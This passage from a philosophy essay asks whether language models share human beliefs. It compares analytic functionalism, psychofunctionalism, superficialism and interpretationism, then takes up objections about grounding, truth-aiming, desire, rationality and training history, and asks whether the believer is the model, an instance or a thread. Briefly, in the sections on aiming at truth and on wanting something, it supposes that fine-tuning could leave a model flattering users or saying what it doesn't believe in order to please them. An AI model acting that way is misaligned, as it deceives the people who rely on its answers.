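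A later experiment by Zanna and Cooper supports the idea that discomfort drives the change. Students wrote essays in favour of banning controversial speakers from campus, which most of them opposed. Those who had freely agreed to write the essay tended to move towards its position. But the change was much rarer among students who had taken a pill of powdered milk that they were told would make them tense. They could blame the pill for their unease, so they had no need to change their minds.

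The modern evidence for cognitive dissonance theory is weaker. "A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance" (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) reports an essay experiment of this type, run in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants. Writing against their own opinion shifted participants' attitudes, compared with writing on a neutral subject. But feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference, although the theory predicts that it should. It would be odd to deny that language models have beliefs because they lack this effect, when the human participants didn't show it either.

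Mandelbaum thinks that people keep their beliefs in many separate stores, which can contradict one another. Lewis once gave himself as an example. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's *The Fragmentation of Belief* discusses two popular alternatives, a box that holds all of a person's beliefs and a single web that connects them.

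In "Knowledge Partitioning", Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked expert firefighters to predict how bushfires would spread when the wind and the slope pushed in opposite directions. The experts made different predictions for physically identical fires, depending on whether the fire was to be put out or had been lit by firefighters to control another. Psychologists generally accept that people can hold inconsistent opinions, but they disagree about whether separate stores explain the inconsistency or whether one store with patchy access would explain it just as well.

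This finding helps the case for model beliefs more than it hurts it. Congdon complained that a prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, but such inconsistency looks less alien if human experts also change their predictions with the framing. The degree of inconsistency still matters, because an expert who gives two answers about fires is more consistent than a system that gives a new answer whenever someone rewords the question.

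In one case the empirical clause conflicts with the platitude. The toy theory's revision clause requires beliefs to weaken in the face of contrary evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that when people hold a belief extremely strongly, contrary evidence makes them believe it more, and they cite Festinger's study of a group whose prophecy failed. If that were a law, a model that sensibly gave up its strongest opinions when the evidence went against them would satisfy Lewis's clause and fail theirs. But Wood and Porter ("The Elusive Backfire Effect", 2019) tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable effect of this kind. People generally moved towards the facts, so a psychofunctionalist who adopted the clause in 2017 should probably have dropped it by 2019.

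None of this refutes psychofunctionalism, because its defenders can drop a claim about human belief when the evidence for it fails. But their verdict on language models is provisional, since revising the psychology of human belief could change it even if we learned nothing new about the models.

### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends superficialism, the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts that are comparatively easy to observe. These facts are dispositions to act, to have conscious experiences and to move into other mental states. The film-goer is disposed to write "Fincher" in a quiz, to feel surprised if the poster names someone else, and to conclude that *Seven* and *Fight Club* have the same director. On his view, her belief consists in having enough of this pattern,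 just as being an extravert consists in tending to act and feel like one. The mechanism in her head that supports the pattern doesn't matter, so he thinks the search for hidden laws and stores is a mistake.

Some of the dispositions are tendencies to form further beliefs or intentions. Schwitzgebel would Ramsify all of these at once, leaving only terms for behaviour and conscious experience. His O-terms are therefore richer than those of the toy theory, which didn't mention experience.

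Schwitzgebel supports the view with an argument that reverses the one about schmedences. Suppose your friend Trina believes something, while your friend Jordan merely "schmelieves" it. Jordan acts, reasons and feels exactly as Trina does, but has a different internal architecture. You would soon want a word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel offers "lululieve". Since you rarely know the architecture of people you meet, you would use "lululieve" nearly all the time. He concludes that "believe" meant the same thing all along, or should have.

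The argument makes a good case for having the broad sense of "belief", but a weaker case against having the narrow one. If Trina and Jordan respond differently to a particular method of persuasion, their dispositions differ and Jordan never fitted the description. If they respond identically to everything, it is hard to see what use a psychologist could make of any remaining difference between them. But language models, unlike Jordan, match human dispositions only in some respects, and we need to know which departures matter.

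Because Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of belief, he thinks a system without any could be at best a borderline believer. (Whether that requirement is fair is a separate question.) For practical purposes he introduces belief\*, with an asterisk, which leaves experience out. A language model believes\* that $p$ if it

- consistently answers that $p$ when someone asks;
- often brings up $p$ where it is relevant to something else;
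- rarely denies $p$, or claims not to know;
- combines $p$ with its other beliefs\* to reach conclusions that matter for its answers;
- keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence against $p$.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models generally didn't meet these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese on the periodic table, and in one answer it first named iron, then listed the elements correctly and ended with cobalt. But he thought models did well enough on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Developers have since replaced the models in his examples, so his overall judgment is out of date. The conditions still apply to one proposition at a time, so a model could believe\* that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and have no stable opinion about who edited it.

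Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions can't explain what people do. In one of their examples, people who have to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. The natural explanation is that the second group represents its task in a form that contains "not", which takes longer to process. A superficialist can record the difference in speed as another disposition, but still has to explain where it comes from.

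In reply to a related complaint, Schwitzgebel argues that "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. For example, a glass can break because it was fragile. He seems right about the word, but this doesn't explain the card result.

*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) raises a better objection to theories of stored representations, which it calls the Problem of Tacit Belief. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127. Does she store each of these beliefs separately? Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this question has an empirical answer. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it, so response times can help to separate what a person has stored from what she works out on the spot. They add that some stored items, such as an old password,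 are slow to retrieve, so response times alone won't settle the matter.

The same dispute could arise over a model that outputs the sentence "There are fewer than 127 planets." A superficialist doesn't need to know whether the model retrieved this claim or derived it. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, the claim would be a belief in the strict sense only if the model had stored it.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

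Interpretationists go further. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system really is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* notes that this could make a thermometer a believer. Dennett answers that attributing beliefs to a thing must let us explain more than we could by treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermometer fails this test, since anyone who knows how it works gains nothing by adding that it believes the room is warm.

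Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a view they call objective interpretationism. They argue that, just as tectonic plates exist if they belong to the best theory of the geological data, beliefs exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour. That theory need not mention structured representations inside the system. They also reject the idea that these are "as if" beliefs, since nobody thinks tectonic plates are "as if" plates.

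The analogy between beliefs and tectonic plates is weaker support than it first appears for the view that we shouldn't look for beliefs inside the system. Geologists treat plates as things that push against each other and cause earthquakes, and they investigate the plates' thickness and composition. If beliefs are like plates in this way, it is reasonable to look for them inside the system.

Interpretationists also have a practical argument. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which match internal patterns to beliefs and desires are too fragile to support the conclusions researchers want to draw, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. This could be true even if functionalism is correct. If current tools measure a state's role badly, we should trust the measurements less, but we don't have to change the definition of belief.

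Even a theory that doesn't require inner structure requires behaviour to fit a pattern. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations and dispositions to act separately. They think the crucial question about dispositions is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and their conclusion is only tentative. If a model answered the same question with "Fincher" or "Tarantino" at random, an interpreter would have very little to explain.

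Interpretationism has the awkward consequence that something can share a human belief even if nothing inside it resembles inference or memory. Schwitzgebel imagines an object made of solid balsa wood that behaves in every possible situation like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Interpretationists would have to say that the object believes this too. Anyone who accepts this consequence can settle whether a model shares our beliefs by watching what it does. Functionalists can't accept the consequence, because they think that the processes between input and output are part of what belief is.

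### Block's dilemma

The philosopher Ned Block described the general difficulty in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978). Functionalist theories that define mental states by coarse roles attribute them to systems that don't seem to have minds, and Block called these theories liberal. Theories that define mental states by fine roles deny them to creatures that seem to have minds but don't work as we do, and he called these chauvinist.

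A coarse theory can count too many systems as believers. On one popular account, to believe that $p$ is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if $p$ were true. *AI Wellbeing* observes that a simple program trained by reward could then have beliefs, provided it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that served its goals. Most people would think that belief requires more than this.

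Psychofunctionalism is Block's main example of a theory that denies mental states to too many creatures. He imagines that we meet Martians, read their novels, watch their films, and understand each other perfectly well. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that the processes underlying human and Martian behavior are very different. A psychofunctionalist who defines belief by the human processes has to say that the Martians never believed anything. Schwitzgebel similarly objects that a close study of human architecture will produce a science of humans, or perhaps of mammals, but not of belief in general.

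Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's verdicts on language agents fit this pattern. Lewis's version readily implies that the agents in Smallville can have beliefs, while a psychofunctionalist "may not grant" this. Their only reason for the second verdict is that the internal constitution of these systems differs so much from ours. That isn't enough, because a psychofunctional theory is still a theory of roles, so a difference in constitution matters only if some generalisation about human belief fails as a result.

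An agent that stores sentences in a memory file satisfies most of the toy theory but fails at least two of the clauses on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list. A stored sentence doesn't become more convincing with age, and nothing in the system's description suggests that recording a contradictory sentence puts the agent in a state it is motivated to escape. The two theories therefore disagree about the agent even though we know how it works.

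The charge of chauvinism is also weaker here than elsewhere. It works against someone who claims to have said what belief is for every possible creature, but the question here is whether the film-goer and the model share a type of state. If the model's state works differently enough, "no" is the right answer and not a prejudice. It would be chauvinist to exclude the model because of a difference that has little to do with belief.

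### Which clauses are central

Psychofunctionalists can therefore reply to Block that only the explanatorily central clauses should count. Some such restriction is necessary. Porot and Mandelbaum report a brain-imaging study of smokers in which activity associated with learning from reward was equally high whenever people believed their cigarettes contained nicotine, whether or not they did. The activity was lower when people smoked real cigarettes that they believed were nicotine-free. This is a generalisation about the effects of human belief, but a model's failure to satisfy it is no reason to conclude that the model has no beliefs.

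Porot and Mandelbaum expect more precise models of belief to help separate its core features from the inessential ones. But we still need to say what makes a feature core.

Perhaps ordinary judgement should decide which theory fixes the role. Grzankowski and colleagues think that any departure from what people naturally say counts against a scientific theory of belief and needs a justification. If people readily apply "belief" to language models, that is a reason to look for a kind of state that would make what they say true. Clauses that models don't satisfy would then be poor candidates for the core of the role.

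They allow that one can justify a departure by explaining why people get it wrong, and such an explanation exists for chatbots. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that companies deliberately design these products so that users respond to them as they do to people. What users say about chatbots may therefore reflect the design more than the concept of belief. Judgements about Martians, animals or patients with brain damage would be better evidence, although they won't always agree.

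Shevlin uses aphantasia to show how ordinary concepts differ. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many do well on tasks that others solve by rotating an image in their heads. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it, so imagery, as we ordinarily think of it, seems to require a certain mechanism. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep". He thinks belief is comparatively "shallow", which would mean that facts about a system's mechanism seldom rule out its having beliefs.

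He may be right, but the aphantasia case doesn't show it. That would take a parallel case in which people had the usual abilities without the usual mechanism and we still said they believed things. Schwitzgebel's imaginary aliens come closest, but they have conscious experiences like ours, which makes it easier to call them believers. Shevlin also concedes that distinctions like this can be accidents of language. English speakers, for example, say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim.

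We can also ask which generalisations depend on which others, a test that relies less on usage. According to dissonance theory, the participants who received \$1 changed their minds because they combined "I lied" with "I had no good reason to" and drew an unwelcome conclusion about themselves. This explanation requires inference, but people could still reason about directors, fires and party invitations without feeling the discomfort. Inference is therefore more central to belief than dissonance is, and would be even if every dissonance experiment had replicated. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take a similar view, doubting that any feature of belief is a better candidate for being essential than its readiness to combine with other beliefs and yield new ones.

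The drawback of this test is that the clauses about evidence, inference and action will probably rank highest, and common sense already supplied those. A psychofunctionalist who keeps only those clauses has moved most of the way back to Lewis's view, and towards the liberal side of Block's dilemma.

Experiments can still add detail about how the central processes work. Reverberi and colleagues (2012), whose study Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", then flashed a "3" too briefly for them to notice consciously. This made people quicker to respond to "8", but flashing "8" did not make them quicker to respond to "3". An association between the two numbers would probably work in both directions, so the result suggests that unconscious inference follows the logical form of the sentence.

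The toy theory's inference clause requires only that a believer tend to reach the right conclusion. A clause based on this experiment would also require that the believer reach it because of the form of the premises. A model in which "Fincher" and *Fight Club* merely activated each other might satisfy the first clause for a while but would fail the second. This difference in how the state produces conclusions affects what the model will conclude about the next film, whereas the nicotine result has no such effect.

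It seems best to start from the common-sense clauses and add an experimental one only if the finding has replicated and other generalisations about belief depend on it. Inference that follows logical form is a reasonable candidate, though a single laboratory result needs further support. Dissonance and backfire don't qualify because they fail to replicate. Fragmented storage is better allowed than required, because a person with perfectly consistent opinions would still have beliefs. The choice also depends somewhat on what one wants to explain. A researcher who studies persuasion might reasonably treat perseverance as central, while someone who wants to predict quiz answers could ignore it. Anyone who reports that a model does or doesn't share our kind of belief should therefore name the theory they used.

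| Theory | Clauses that fix the role | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic functionalism (Lewis) | Platitudes about evidence, inference, action, assertion, revision and memory | An inner state with these causes and effects, such as a stored sentence that guides a language agent's plans |
| Psychofunctionalism (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Experimental generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs | Human findings that replicate, the same patterns in the model, and an inner state that produces them |
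| Superficialism (Schwitzgebel) | Stable dispositions to act, reason and feel as a believer does | Consistent answers and inferences across many situations; for full belief, evidence of experience as well |
| Interpretationism (Goldstein and Lederman) | No clauses about inner structure; the beliefs and desires that best explain behaviour | Successful prediction, such as Smolin and Wilder's use of one inferred number to predict a capable model's estimates and bets |

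## Requirements that would rule language models out

Whichever theory of belief we start from, some philosophers and computer scientists would add a requirement that language models seem bound to fail. They might say, for instance, that a believer must be able to check its opinions against the world, or must want or feel something. If any such requirement is correct and models fail it, we can conclude that they have no beliefs without checking whether any of their states meets the theory's other conditions.

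A requirement can't be part of what belief is if it would exclude humans whom everyone counts as believers. This test applies to all of these requirements, but passing it isn't enough. Requiring believers to have livers would exclude no living human, but that requirement doesn't belong in a definition of belief. A requirement also has to matter to the way beliefs respond to evidence, support inferences or guide action.

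### Contact with the world

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines Alice asking Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it is Burundi. Alice then gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering program that runs on a language model. If Alice doubts Bob's answer, he can look it up, ask someone who knows the region or debate it with her, but BOT can do none of these things. Shanahan concludes that BOT has no beliefs in the full sense, because having beliefs about the world we share requires a general ability to update them on evidence from that world.

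He is harsher about the language model inside BOT. He compares knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" to knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. But the comparison doesn't show that a network can't predict a word by knowing a fact. There is a fact about Burundi, and a network that registered it might predict the word better.

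A related worry is that a model's states aren't about Burundi, or anything else. Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" (1990) is that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine a brilliant octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. One islander then describes a catapult she has invented. They argue that the octopus can't know what she is talking about, because it has never seen anything on land.

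Goldstein and Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects what a network learns, so a causal chain runs from cats to the network. They add that a state can represent something that didn't cause it. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because falling pressure causes both. They have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they think a clever enough one could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models form such explicit hypotheses.

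Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, deny that there is a symbol grounding problem. They call this kind of objection a "game of lacks" and start instead from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, they then argue that answering a question makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so ChatGPT must have those too. For a functionalist, this argument assumes what is in dispute, which is whether ChatGPT answers questions in a sense that requires beliefs or only produces the sentences that someone with beliefs would produce.

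The strictest version of the requirement, that every belief needs direct contact with its subject, fails the human check. The film-goer has never met Fincher, and most people who believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda have visited neither country. Under this version, nobody today could believe anything about ancient Rome. Shanahan avoids this problem by requiring only a general ability to update on evidence. People have that ability, and it matters to belief because it is more or less what the evidence and revision clauses describe. His requirement is therefore fair, but a language model could also meet it.

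Shanahan agrees, and explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he was discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate, not claiming that systems built on language models can't have beliefs. He thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers add images, then tools such as web search, and finally a body in the real world or a game. His example of the word's ordinary use is a person who goes over to a pot, looks inside and reports whether it is full. A text-only chatbot can't do that, but an agent that opens a file to check for errors, finds one and changes its plan is doing something fairly similar. Many of the systems people now use can do this.

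Images don't automatically solve the problem. Shanahan points out that a model might say "dog" because of a kennel in the picture. We can test for this by showing the model dogs without kennels and kennels without dogs. With tools, we can give a model evidence that contradicts its training and see whether it changes its answer and adjusts its other answers to match.

Even a model that does well on such tests may forget the result by the next conversation. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that believers ought to give up a belief when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do, so a state that can't change in response to such evidence isn't a belief. This seems to exclude anything stored in a model's fixed weights. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation, so a model's active states could meet Helton's requirement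 even if the states stored in its weights don't.

A demand for lasting revision might exclude some humans. People with severe amnesia can accept a correction and lose it within minutes, and we don't usually conclude that they believe nothing. Someone could reply, borrowing Lewis's treatment of the madman, that amnesiacs are exceptions in a population whose corrections normally last, whereas an ordinary chatbot without a memory file is typical of its kind. The choice of population therefore matters again, and it is a reason to be more careful about a model's stored beliefs than about its active ones.

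### Aiming at truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that truth is belief's standard of correctness, and that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. In their example, you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. You haven't made a mistake, but you would have if you believed it, even if the belief made you a more confident cook.

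Hofweber and colleagues think that the standard for a state inside a network depends on the state's function. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, its only function is to help predict the training text. If most of that text wrongly credited *Fight Club* to Tarantino, a state that represented Tarantino as the director would fulfill that function perfectly. Similarly, a simple but false inner model of the world might predict the text better than an accurate one. They conclude that a language model with only this training has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world.

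Chatbots get further training, called fine-tuning. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to produce answers that would get higher ratings. If raters reward truth, Hofweber and colleagues argue, being true can become part of what the inner states are for, and the states can become beliefs. They think a camera could have the same effect, as could training on text that developers had chosen because it was true. (It wouldn't be enough for the text to happen to be true.)

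Mollo and Millière, as described by Millière and Buckner, make a similar argument about what it takes for a model's states to represent the world. They argue that what the states were selected for matters, and that fine-tuning can select states for their contribution to factual accuracy. On their view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. If they are right, a text-only chatbot might be better placed to represent the world than a robot whose training never rewarded accuracy.

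Raters reward answers they think are true, so a rater who thinks Tarantino directed *Fight Club* will mark the right answer wrong. Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry themselves, but it can't be decisive, because human learning has the same flaw. Teachers reward the answers they agree with, and natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, whether or not their beliefs were true.

A more worrying fact is that raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or flattering. If fine-tuning preserved a state because it led the model to tell people what they wanted to hear, that state would have a different function from a belief. We can find out which function a state has by looking at questions where the raters' likely opinions differ from the facts. Some training also ties the reward to the facts more directly, for instance by running a program the model wrote to see whether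 it works.

If training history decides whether a network can have beliefs, two identical networks can differ in whether they qualify. In the 2022 paper, Shanahan imagines training a network from scratch on human ratings alone, with an enormous number of raters and an enormous amount of time. It would eventually match the abilities of a network that had learned from text. Suppose that the two networks ended up with the same weights, and that the raters had rewarded truth. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, only the network trained on ratings could have beliefs, although no experiment on the finished networks could tell them apart. A functionalist who defines belief by what a state does now should find that hard to accept.

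Such a functionalist can still keep most of the requirement's appeal. Someone who learns that she isn't the head chef will stop believing that she is, but she can go on imagining it. So part of what it means for belief to aim at truth is that evidence that a belief is false tends to remove it. The revision clause already requires this, and we can test whether a model meets that clause without knowing how the model acquired its weights.

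### Wanting something

Lewis defines belief and desire together, so a model in which nothing plays the role of desire has no beliefs under his theory, however well it reasons.

Goldstein and Levinstein take this objection more seriously than any other. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they conclude that models represent the world but leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act. They don't see it as a problem that many models can only write text, since a human who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires.

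Goldstein and Levinstein take early evidence from games to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other players. Mei and colleagues (2024), for example, had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. One of the older models offered more if it had previously played the recipient. This seems to be weak evidence of game-theoretic reasoning, since anything earlier in a conversation can affect what a model writes next.

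Coding agents are better evidence. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests, and try something else when the tests fail. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes that a certain line is at fault. Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations: users set the agent's goals, the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced competing tendencies with no clear order of priority.

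None of the three would disqualify a human. An employee can want to fix a fault that her manager told her to fix. Someone with amnesia still wants things, and most people have motives that conflict. A patchwork of motives could still be too disorderly for goals to explain anything, but that is a matter of degree.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a higher standard for desire. According to Millière and Buckner, he thinks a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning, and it must have acquired a coherent, integrated set of them through learning. Most current agents get their goals from designers, so they would be agents without desires in the full human sense. But small children believe many things without having a very coherent set of goals, and the action clause requires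 only a state that combines with belief to produce suitable acts.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to say what the model is trying to do. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the behaviour, and the model often says things it doesn't believe.

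The reply about pleasing the user is risky because it could explain away any inconsistency. It would need independent evidence that the model represented one thing while its output stated another. The idea of separate agents fits Lewis's definition quite well, since a desire has to exist alongside the belief but only has to last long enough for the belief to guide more than one act. Goldstein and Levinstein propose a suitable experiment, which is to change the prompts in a game and see whether the model's strategy stays the same. They also expect the question to be easier for those who define belief by inner roles than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states.

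### Being rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, offer an argument that doesn't depend on senses, training or goals. We can set it out like this:

- If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
- If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
- So ChatGPT doesn't think.

The argument is valid, because nothing can be both rational and not rational. The first premise comes from the idea that thinkers are rational by nature, and the second from the claim that ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. If the argument works, it also counts against ChatGPT having beliefs, since a thing that can't think can hardly draw conclusions from what it believes.

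Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that "not rational" is ambiguous. Something is irrational if it falls short of rational standards, and arational if those standards don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a person who has contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, and a toaster, which is arational. If ChatGPT is irrational, it thinks, since only a thinker can be irrational, and the first premise is false. If it is arational, it may still think in some way that isn't open to rational criticism.

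Checking the requirement against humans supports Cappelen and Dever's criticism of the first premise. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and many will tell you how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark without noticing that it was Noah's. If thinkers had to respond correctly to evidence every time, no human would be a thinker. So "rational" has to mean something weaker, such as responding correctly for the most part. The second premise then has to be that ChatGPT falls below this weaker standard, and a collection of its mistakes doesn't establish that. Cappelen and Dever call the move from poor performance to the absence of a mind the "performance–existence fallacy". Their counterexample is children, who have minds even though they will burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to.

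Stoljar and Zhang could answer that ChatGPT has a more basic problem than a tendency to make mistakes. It may respond only to which words go together, and never to what the evidence supports. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves come close to this view in *How LLMs Might Think*, which concludes that if language models think at all, they do so purely by association, without inference. That would preserve the claim that models think but seriously weaken the claim that they believe, because a state that only called up its associates would fail the inference clause, which is one of the most central.

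We can investigate whether language models only associate. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models can form a circuit for solving syllogisms, whatever the syllogisms are about. When the logical answer conflicts with knowledge stored elsewhere in the model, that knowledge can override the circuit. If this holds up, it counts against the view that the models only associate. Their errors would also be rather like human ones, since people's knowledge interferes with their logic in much the same way.

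### Feeling convinced

Schwitzgebel thinks the film-goer's belief includes a disposition to feel surprised if she sees the wrong name on a poster. If he is right, we can't say a model fully shares her belief until we know whether it has experiences, and that question is far from settled.

Belief doesn't require an actual feeling. People believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep, and drivers don't feel conviction about which pedal is the brake. But Schwitzgebel requires only a disposition to have the feelings in suitable circumstances, which a sleeping person has, so the human check doesn't rule out his version.

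Surprise makes the film-goer look at the poster again and wonder whether she was wrong. A model might have a state with the same effects on its attention and later answers, whether or not that state felt like anything. A functionalist can include those effects in the definition and leave out the experience.

Some human cases suggest that a person can keep a belief after losing the feeling that normally goes with it. People with derealisation say that their surroundings feel unreal, but they know that the surroundings are real and behave accordingly. They are still conscious, so they don't show that something with no experiences at all could believe things.

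Grzankowski and colleagues regard belief as a metaphysically undemanding state but advise much more caution about consciousness. Someone who thinks belief includes experience will refuse to treat the two separately, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the disagreement. It is sensible to state the result conditionally, as Schwitzgebel's belief\* allows. A model could share everything in the film-goer's belief except the experience, and those who think experience essential would then have to explain what difference its absence makes.

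### A history of predicting text

Suppose a model writes "I'm sure it was Fincher." Training gave it a tendency to continue text as people do, and people write sentences like that. If this explains the output, we may have no reason to suppose that the model believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues call this argument the "etiological strategy" ("etiology" means causal history). It is meant to remove our reason for thinking that a model meets the existing definition of belief, not to add a requirement to that definition.

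The crudest version of the argument is that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it would be wrong to say it is just that and has no value. A more careful critic would say that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding questions. If it does, the critic has accepted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed the conclusion. They are right that the word "just" proves nothing, but the dilemma is a little unfair. A critic can offer to explain the outputs, described neutrally as strings of characters, and then ask what evidence is left for anything more.

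The answer depends on how the trained network produces those strings. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens because its developers trained it to predict tokens. Training selects whatever improves prediction, which for a physics textbook may include some grasp of physics.

We can't always work out from a network's training objective alone which method the network is using. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a small experiment in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first, the network memorised its examples, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. After much more training on the same objective, it had developed a general method that worked on new sums too, and it then lost the memorised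 answers.

The etiological strategy would also rule out human beliefs if it were applied to people. The film-goer says "Fincher" because she read the credits, and because brains that learn from others helped her ancestors survive. That history explains how she came to have the belief, but the belief still explains what she writes in the quiz. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly conclude that the strategy isn't conclusive, and that it tends to beg the question against people who think that models have mental states. A history of being trained to predict text would rule out belief only if that training couldn't produce a system with beliefs.

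The strategy does work against models' reports about themselves, which Keeling and Street set aside for the same reason. It would be much harder to use against a state inside the network that changed when the model read a correction and also changed the model's conclusions about Fincher's other films.

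## Finding the believer and the candidate state

Suppose a user gets a chatbot to agree that Tarantino directed *Fight Club*, while the same model names Fincher in thousands of other conversations. Does the model believe both? Each clause of the toy theory is about a single subject, $s$, so we have to decide what $s$ is before looking for a belief in a language model.

### The model, the conversation or the persona

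*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises Chalmers's three objections to the obvious candidate for the believer, the trained model (the network with its fixed weights). The model is an abstract function that nobody need be running, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs describes it. Choosing a running model would avoid only the first objection. Choosing a piece of hardware doesn't help either, because a provider may spread one conversation over servers in several places, and each server handles many conversations at once.

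Chalmers concludes that users talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines run it. Some chatbots switch models partway through a conversation, for example to one that reasons at greater length, and each model then has its own virtual instance. Chalmers wants the user to be talking to one thing throughout, so he identifies that thing with the thread, the whole series of instances that handle the conversation in turn.

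Goldstein and Lederman also identify the believer as an instance, but they argue from interpretationism. They look for the thing whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires to it. The model as a whole fails this test, but a single instance does much better, since we can usually predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to do what the prompt asks. On either view, the instance talking to the persuasive user might believe that Tarantino directed the film while the other instances believe that Fincher did, without any single believer holding contradictory beliefs.

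The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasts through a conversation as a believer would have to. According to Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, he holds that the characters users seem to meet are only projections in the user's mind. He argues that each processing step inherits only the transcript and the same weights from the previous one, which is too little to connect one moment of a mind to the next.

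Beckmann and Butlin reply that a transformer, the kind of network behind these chatbots, passes on much more than the transcript. Its attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, they compute a key, which is like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information. The program keeps both in the KV cache, and when the network reaches a later token, it retrieves the values whose keys are relevant. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these key-value pairs (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens).

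That number doesn't prove much, because plenty of mindless systems move a lot of data around. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude started the second line, and it kept influencing the words until the line ended in "rabbit". Until then, the plan did not appear in the transcript. If a plan can persist like this, a belief presumably can too.

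The same example counts against Chalmers's threads. If the provider switches models after "His hunger", the new model can't use the old cache, so it has to process the transcript again with its own weights and may settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a change of model results in a new mind. This seems right for beliefs. A doctor who takes over a colleague's patient may end up agreeing with the colleague about everything, but she got her beliefs from the notes and doesn't inherit doubts the colleague never wrote down. When the same model moves to another server, the rebuilt cache is almost identical to the old one, so it is reasonable to say that the same instance continues.

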